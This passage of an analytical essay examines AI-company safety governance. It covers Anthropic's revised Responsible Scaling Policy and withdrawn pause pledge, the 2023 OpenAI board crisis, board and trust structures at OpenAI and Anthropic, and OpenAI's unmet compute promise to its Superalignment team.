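The goals appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One is for the company's own attacks on its models to find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme find combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these "public goals" on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will be enough to get most of the work done. He compares the change to a runner aiming for a personal record instead of a world record, and improving more as a result.

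In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the dangers of its public models and of some it uses only internally, and explains its decision to continue. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors, must also approve it.

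Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk and covers a model that passes the new threshold for automating AI research. A model passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a year at double speed would have to bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

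Karnofsky accepts that this threshold is probably too high and partly blames a lack of time. He also advises caution because Anthropic would struggle to answer an unfair review in public without revealing secrets, and because many of the qualified people have friends at the company or hope for donations from its staff. Anthropic has been running pilot reviews before it is required to. But until a model passes the threshold, Anthropic still makes the findings itself, even though unwelcome ones would hurt it.

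An appendix on competitors keeps part of the promise to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good. It will also make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that it could adopt at no greater cost than the rival, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

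Anthropic has thus agreed to use a lead for safety, as the leader does in Armstrong's race model, but it has not promised to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Version 3.1 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Karnofsky keeps a private document about when he thinks a pause would be right, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot hold Anthropic to it.

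### Two explanations from one company

Anthropic's official explanation for withdrawing the promise is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also blames the ambiguity of the tests and a political climate hostile to regulation.

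Karnofsky supports the same change but says he does not regard the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also does not think the change was a response to recent political news. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 activation, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed.

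What would help depends on which explanation is right. If the official explanation is right, companies want restraint but cannot be sure that their rivals will show it too, so inspections and conditional promises could slow them all down. If Karnofsky is right, some companies would not accept restraint whatever their rivals offered, and only a government could impose it. He favours much stronger regulation than now exists. He says the old policy was never meant to bring about a voluntary pause, and he doubts that such a policy would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own.

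A company interested only in profit and a company whose leaders sincerely believed that falling behind would make the world less safe would probably both have dropped the promise and kept the protections they could keep while staying competitive. The withdrawal alone is therefore not enough to determine Anthropic's motive. But the company's safety-minded staff did not prevent it, and one of the people most committed to such policies had come to think the promise was harmful.

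### The case against the withdrawal

Critics object first to how Anthropic presented the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied them to the mast, meaning that it would keep the company from giving in to later temptation. He added that people who predicted the company would use its right to revise the policy were often dismissed and insulted. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Anthropic benefited from appearing to have made a stronger promise than the one it had written down, because a reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win trust.

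A promise matters most when the person who made it would rather not keep it. If Anthropic can rewrite a rule as soon as it threatens to become burdensome, the rule does little to constrain the company's judgment at the time, which was its purpose. Karnofsky replies that the policy was not easy to change, since the revision took a year of hard work. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is a betrayal, because a rigid rule written in ignorance can force a company into burdensome action that makes nobody safer. This is a real danger when the technology changes so quickly, but Anthropic itself judges the merits of each revision, under the same pressure that he says affects its risk assessments.

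Anthropic also gave up a possible way to warn the public. Under the old policy it would have had to stop, or invoke the escape clause and press the government to act. Either would have shown the public that a leading developer considered its technology too dangerous to continue with as normal. Karnofsky expects that the company would only have looked deluded while its rivals raised more money. Other developers would also have learned that a company can invoke such a clause and nothing happens. One reader replied that companies themselves help create political will, and that a company whose incentives force it to give up something important for human survival should say so as loudly as it can.

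Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, took a less charitable view. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the change as a strategic announcement that the company is "open for business". She already had a low opinion of the policy because it dealt with future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the year of internal argument that Karnofsky describes, although a change that was long debated can still come at a commercially useful time.

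Williams and Freund viewed version 3 negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since reporting high risk will draw much less attention than breaking a promise. They are less worried than some because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would have liked more firm commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

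They credit Anthropic with lowering none of its existing protections and with explaining its decisions to go ahead in a more structured way than any other frontier developer. They compare three options the company had. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could admit, as it did, that it would not pause alone. They prefer the honest admission. However, under version 3 Anthropic is still tempted to play down its share of the danger, because it can justify a release by pointing to its rivals, provided that it explains itself and the board and the trust agree.

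### The statement of November 2026

The dispute became much more public when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. They also say it used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center also contrasted Anthropic's branding with its conduct in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin, in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center's three main charges were the dropped promise to pause, Anthropic's pitch to investors and its lobbying.

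The signatories include Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks, in *AISN #86* (2026), counted more than 1,000 of them by 24 November. The breadth of the list shows that many different kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that they object to losing the promise to pause, which an accelerationist is unlikely to want back. "Quietly" also poorly describes the February change, since Anthropic announced it, explained it and recorded it in a public changelog. The complaint is stronger where it contrasts the company's reputation with its commitments.

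Anthropic has answered such criticism mostly in general terms. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record by citing costly decisions, including a four-month delay in releasing its Mythos model. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic had cited the RSP among its safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development. By then Anthropic was promising to slow down only in the two situations in its appendix on competitors, so a reader could easily have thought the policy was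 stricter than it was.

### What other developers did

The race to the top did happen at first. After Anthropic published the RSP, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, some companies built similar filters against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas. But developers also copied or reinvented the escape clause. OpenAI kept the option to relax its requirements after a rival's release, and Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

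Williams and Freund point out that such clauses differ in whether a company starts from strict or loose requirements. Under the old RSP, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if rivals were lax, as OpenAI can under its clause. Anthropic now starts from looser requirements and will raise them if rivals are strict or far behind. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards. If Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, it stays with the looser requirements, whereas under the old rule it would have kept the strict ones.

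If three companies each promise to be as careful as the other two, their safeguards may stay loose or weaken even if all three are sincere. If they all start with loose safeguards, each waits for the others to move first and nothing improves. If they all start with strict safeguards, those stay strict until one company lapses, and then the others may follow. Anthropic's promise to copy affordable improvements partly solves this problem because it requires only one rival to go first, but it does not cover a safeguard that is expensive for everyone.

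The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors do. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with an outside panel of seven experts. Reviewers said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and ranked its safety framework first, but urged it to reverse the change to its pause commitments.

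Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and David Krueger, who sat on the index's panel, also signed the November statement. The grades therefore reflect a demanding view of what safety requires, but anyone can check the finding that pledges have weakened by comparing successive versions of the companies' own documents.

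The retreat began before version 3, which critics had warned would give other companies an excuse. Anthropic had widened its competitor clause in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published theirs in 2025. Developers under the same commercial pressure were already moving in the same direction, as one would expect if competition decides which promises last. Karnofsky would say they had all discovered the same flaw in the original idea. Whichever explanation is right, no company had yet been tested by a model that it openly judged too dangerous and could not protect.

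## Boards and trusts that can overrule management at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later they agreed to take him back. Managers can rewrite a safety framework they wrote themselves, so it matters whether anyone above them can refuse. Altman's dismissal is the best-documented attempt by overseers at a frontier developer to use their strongest power. OpenAI has since rebuilt its structure, and Anthropic relies on a different one, built around a trust.

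### Why the OpenAI board lost

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and the board's duty was to the mission, not to investors' returns. On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day.

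When the directors fired Altman, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recalls. They gave no example, so anyone inclined to defend the board had no facts to cite. Toner later explained that they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to work against them if he found out. As a result, they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and heard of the decision only shortly before the public did.

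Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Late on 19 November the board named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a research group. The next day more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed.

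Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the board. An employee who resigns alone loses a salary, colleagues and a project, but OpenAI's staff could now leave together and keep all three. The directors could still decide who ran OpenAI, but the company might soon have very few employees left. Holding out would not have slowed the technology much either, because the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had authority over them.

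Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Some probably signed for the money. Others admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and the number of signatures does not show how many employees had each motive.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board under the agreement of 21 November. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new directors.

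### Whether safety was the reason

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

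The directors' accounts mostly agree that the issue was Altman's honesty. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the chair, responded by citing the review.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He acknowledged that much of his evidence was second-hand, largely from one colleague, Mira Murati. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

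So investors did not force through a product that the board considered dangerous. But trust and safety are more closely connected than the review suggests. Part-time directors learn about a model mainly from the managers they supervise, and if they cannot rely on what those managers tell them, they cannot judge whether a release is safe. Toner's third complaint, if accurate, was about this problem. The pressures that brought Altman back would also have been much the same if the directors had objected to a model. They might have won more support by explaining the danger, but the staff would still have had Microsoft's offer and the pending share sale.

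### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Although the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds only 26 per cent of the shares, it controls the company because it can appoint and remove every director. That right is recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who had the power to challenge the conversion.

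The memorandum also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. As described earlier, the chief executive approves changes to those thresholds, but the committee could still halt a release if he loosened them. OpenAI also agreed that the commercial company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

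The weak point is that many directors sit on both boards, so they help to run the company they supervise for the foundation. OpenAI has made some exceptions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, which gives him information that an outside director might otherwise lack.

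Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She added that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the conversion closed, so a delay that took 1 per cent off OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. Because the money is for charity, a director could sincerely believe that losing it would do harm.

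### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for the lasting good of humanity. Unlike OpenAI, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have reasons to weigh the public interest properly at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

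The trust's power grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how a special class of shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it added a second centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares:

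| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
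| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects three directors and settles most questions put to shareholders. The other four seats are filled by a separate vote. The founders win the general vote however the public votes, and issuing more Class A shares does not dilute them. They decide by majority among themselves, so any four of the seven founders control the result, as Wise pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026).

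Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The founders' share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect the majority.

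The trust has the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but its majority is not secure. One of the four seats requires additional approval, as Zinner noted in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so the trustees can fill only three on their own. After Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, the trustees' choices held four seats, but one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). For about five months, the trust therefore lacked a majority, with three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive breaking ties under the charter then in force.

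### Who could block a release

If Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, the trustees cannot forbid it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise against the release and urge the directors they elected to oppose it. If all four of those directors' seats are filled and the four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and order a delay or replace the chief executive. If they do not agree, the trust can replace them, but this takes time and requires candidates willing to serve.

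Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, but in a narrower sense than *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, suggests. The trust must approve any risk report in which Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' conduct. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives their directors a chance to intervene. An ordinary release requires neither approval nor notice.

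At OpenAI, the committee can halt the release without majority support from the commercial board. If the directors resisted, the foundation could replace all of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who above the chief executive can halt a release? | The Safety and Security Committee, directly | The board, where the trust can elect four of seven directors |
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four and the founders, in practice, three |
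| Who chooses the overseers? | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Do the overseers gain if the company grows? | The foundation owns 26%, and many of its directors help to run the company | The trustees have no financial interest |
| Who can change the arrangement? | OpenAI, within its agreements with state attorneys general | All seven co-founders, with a further vote, can dissolve the trust |

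On paper, then, OpenAI's overseers have the more direct power and Anthropic's have the cleaner separation from profit. Neither company combines the two.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If this is right, the trust keeps its board majority only as long as the people it supervises accept it.

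*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, under the original structure, stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had described the stockholders' power as a failsafe for an untried institution, to be used only by a large supermajority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that, under the company's charter, the trust's shares would exist until the trust chose to convert them, and that Anthropic could not disempower their holder in the meantime. The earlier concern could still be valid, however, because the trust is also governed by its own agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October 2026, and loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in it.

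Anthropic's public offering somewhat clarified how its trust can be dissolved. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control.

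The employees' influence depends on which votes count towards that majority. If the founders' special share counts, the seven of them could dissolve the trust alone, and the second condition would add nothing. If only Class A shares count, founders and staff would probably need the support of outside investors. Based on Lichtenberg's figures for the founders' shares and NPR's estimate of staff holdings, the two groups own no more than about a quarter of the company. Because at least a third of all shares carry no vote, that quarter might amount to nearly two-fifths of the Class A votes, which is still not a majority.

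Employees' Class E shares offer a third possibility, the one that best fits Mowshowitz's conclusion. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections. A separate staff vote on the trust's future would give employees real influence over that decision without a say in ordinary business.

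The claim is broadly right, but it understates how hard it is to overrule the trust. Four founders are enough to win a general vote, but one who refuses can save the trust. The founders would also have to abolish, in the middle of a dispute about safety, an institution that Anthropic has presented to investors and the public as a guardian of its mission. They could not quietly reverse a single decision this way. The threat of abolition may still be enough, because trustees who know that the founders and staff are united against them have a reason to give way before anyone calls a vote, much as OpenAI's directors did.

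### Independence, information and willingness to act

The first argument for Anthropic's structure is that it protects the company from investors. Anyone can buy Class A shares, but a shareholder angry about a delayed product cannot replace the directors, and a rival cannot buy control. After the offering, but before the sale of some extra shares, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google held 13.4 per cent, yet their Class N shares give them no general vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and would keep their votes afterwards. Shareholders therefore could not remove a founder who wanted to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

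But the founders' share would protect them equally if they rushed a release that most shareholders thought reckless. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the first day of trading, and their pledges do not remove the pride and competitiveness of people who have built a company.

Investors can also put pressure on a company without using votes. Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, of which about $70.7 billion was due in the year from 30 September 2026, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. To meet commitments of that size, it has to keep its revenue growing and its lenders confident. Several suppliers that own shares in Anthropic also have separate contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to press Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI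 either, but its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff was enough to put pressure on the board.

The trustees can ignore all this much more easily than the founders can, because they own nothing that would lose value in a delay. But they choose their own successors, and Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

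Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of their careers, but it is less clearly a fault, because people with established reputations elsewhere may find it easier to defy a chief executive than researchers who hope to work in the industry. But they will depend on others to tell them when a test result is cause for alarm.

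Information matters at least as much as legal power. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found that they could do little with their authority when they did not trust what they were told. OpenAI has an advantage here because Kolter and Christiano have the technical knowledge to question a safety report, but they still depend on the company to show them the right one. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and, according to Anthropic, advise its leadership as well as select directors. Advising brings them closer to decisions but could also make them reluctant to challenge a plan they helped shape. Outsiders can check little of this at either company. Aprill notes that OpenAI does not have to make much public, and although Anthropic must now report to its shareholders, loops found no such duty for the trust.

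Such guardians have a discouraging record. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a study by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, examines for-profit companies that gave a mission guardian power over their investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on the study, counts only three: in one the arrangement failed spectacularly, in another it had already broken down once, and the third is Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the ice-cream maker's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and a dispute over an ice-cream brand's politics is very different from one over a dangerous AI model. But both earlier guardians ran into trouble when they opposed people who controlled the money or the staff.

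A board's willingness to overrule management is harder to judge than its legal power, which is written in its charter. The OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive in 2023 were willing, and three of the four lost their seats. Their successors may conclude that they should never try it, or that they should first gather evidence, explain their reasons and secure some support among the staff. OpenAI's committee can also halt a single release. Doing so for a stated reason is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees would be less likely to resign over it. Anthropic's trustees have to work through a board, and their long delay in filling its empty seat does not suggest that they were preparing to confront management.

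As of early December 2026, there is no public record of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust stopping a major release. OpenAI did not report the committee overruling anyone in its account of how it approved Astra. Dario Amodei has presented the four-month delay of Mythos as the company's own choice, so the delay is evidence about the managers, not the trust. Either body may have changed a plan in private, and managers may have dropped some proposals because they expected a refusal. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If he or a successor breaks that promise, the trust's directors will be able to intervene only if they are on the board, know about it in time and are prepared to lose the founders' goodwill.

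## The computing power OpenAI promised to its alignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. It never withdrew the promise, but within a year it had dissolved the team it set up for this research, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had received nothing close to a fifth. A board may be able to halt a release, but managers divide up computing power every few months in budget meetings that outsiders rarely hear about. In those meetings, a company can break a safety commitment without announcing it, and perhaps without anyone deciding to.

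### Several promises in one

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Existing methods depend on people judging a system's behaviour, but OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Its new Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to solve the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Leike said of the computing power OpenAI had promised that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

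OpenAI's announcement worded the promise in two ways. At the top, it said the company was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the 20 per cent to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, and added that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. The first wording suggests the new team would get the full 20 per cent, while the second suggests it would share that computing power with other teams.

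The amount was also unclear. "Secured to date" limits the promise to capacity that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much bigger promise because the company was growing. The team did not know how the company would count the 20 per cent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

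The amount of computing power the team would receive depends heavily on how the promise is read. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes the promise, and its capacity doubles every year. The table shows the units the team would receive under each reading, with the team's share of the company's total in brackets.

| Year | Company's capacity | A fifth of the early stock every year | A fifth spread evenly over four years | A fifth left mostly to the last year |
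|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

Newspaper readers might have understood the promise as a fifth of all capacity, which would come to 300 units. Even on the most generous reading in the table, the team's share falls to 2.5 per cent by the fourth year. The 20 units would still be enough for as many experiments of the same size as before, but studying the most capable models takes more computing power as those models grow. On the last reading, the company could also give the team 1 per cent for three years without anyone being able to show that it had broken its promise.

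### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received the promised computing power. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" capacity, but management routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

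According to a 2026 Tech Brew report, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older chips are less powerful, so a share measured in chips would overstate the team's computing power.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company, although he did not formally leave until May. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with management, but if the shortage was there from the start, the ordinary budget process was enough to keep the team from getting the promised computing power even while a co-founder was defending it.

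Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts.

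Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements, revealed the same month, put those shares at risk if they criticised the company. Some may have resented losing an internal fight. However, they all agreed that the team received far less than 20 per cent, and Leike, using his own name, also complained of a shortage of computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

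Altman and Brockman replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That strategy is reasonable, but it differs less from Superalignment's than it sounds, because the team had also planned to study many of its problems by experimenting on existing models.

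### From one team to the whole company

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would uphold the promise, so he did not have to give a percentage (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the computing power for safety efforts across the company, not for a specific team. Altman repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV, describing a commitment of "at least 20%" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

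The 2023 announcement partly supports them, since OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute. But it had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's version, testing and filtering ChatGPT could count towards the 20 per cent. OpenAI would have to do much of that anyway to sell the product, so it could meet the restated promise while devoting very little computing power to aligning superintelligence.

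### Why each refusal looks reasonable

Suppose a research executive has 1,000 spare chips for the next three months. A product team needs them to finish a model that launches in six weeks, and can estimate the revenue the company would lose by launching late. An alignment team wants them for an experiment that may find nothing and would be just as useful next quarter. The executive gives the chips to the product team. If another launch takes priority every quarter, the alignment team still won't have run its experiment after two years, even though each decision was defensible.

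Nobody had to be hostile to safety for this to happen, and OpenAI has treated other research similarly. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the company had also refused or cut requests from researchers who did not work on language models, and that the teams behind its video and image generators were short of resources. In December 2025, as competing models from Google and Anthropic were winning praise, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. A person quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* said that life at the company "becomes increasingly political" for researchers outside the central teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, maintains that the company remains committed to long-term research and that putting research to use makes its science better.

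The Superalignment team had trouble getting computing power because the executives who could approve its requests were also responsible for work that would have lost the chips. Launch dates also limit the time for safety testing. Sources cited by Fortune (2024) said staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in the week Sutskever and Leike left.

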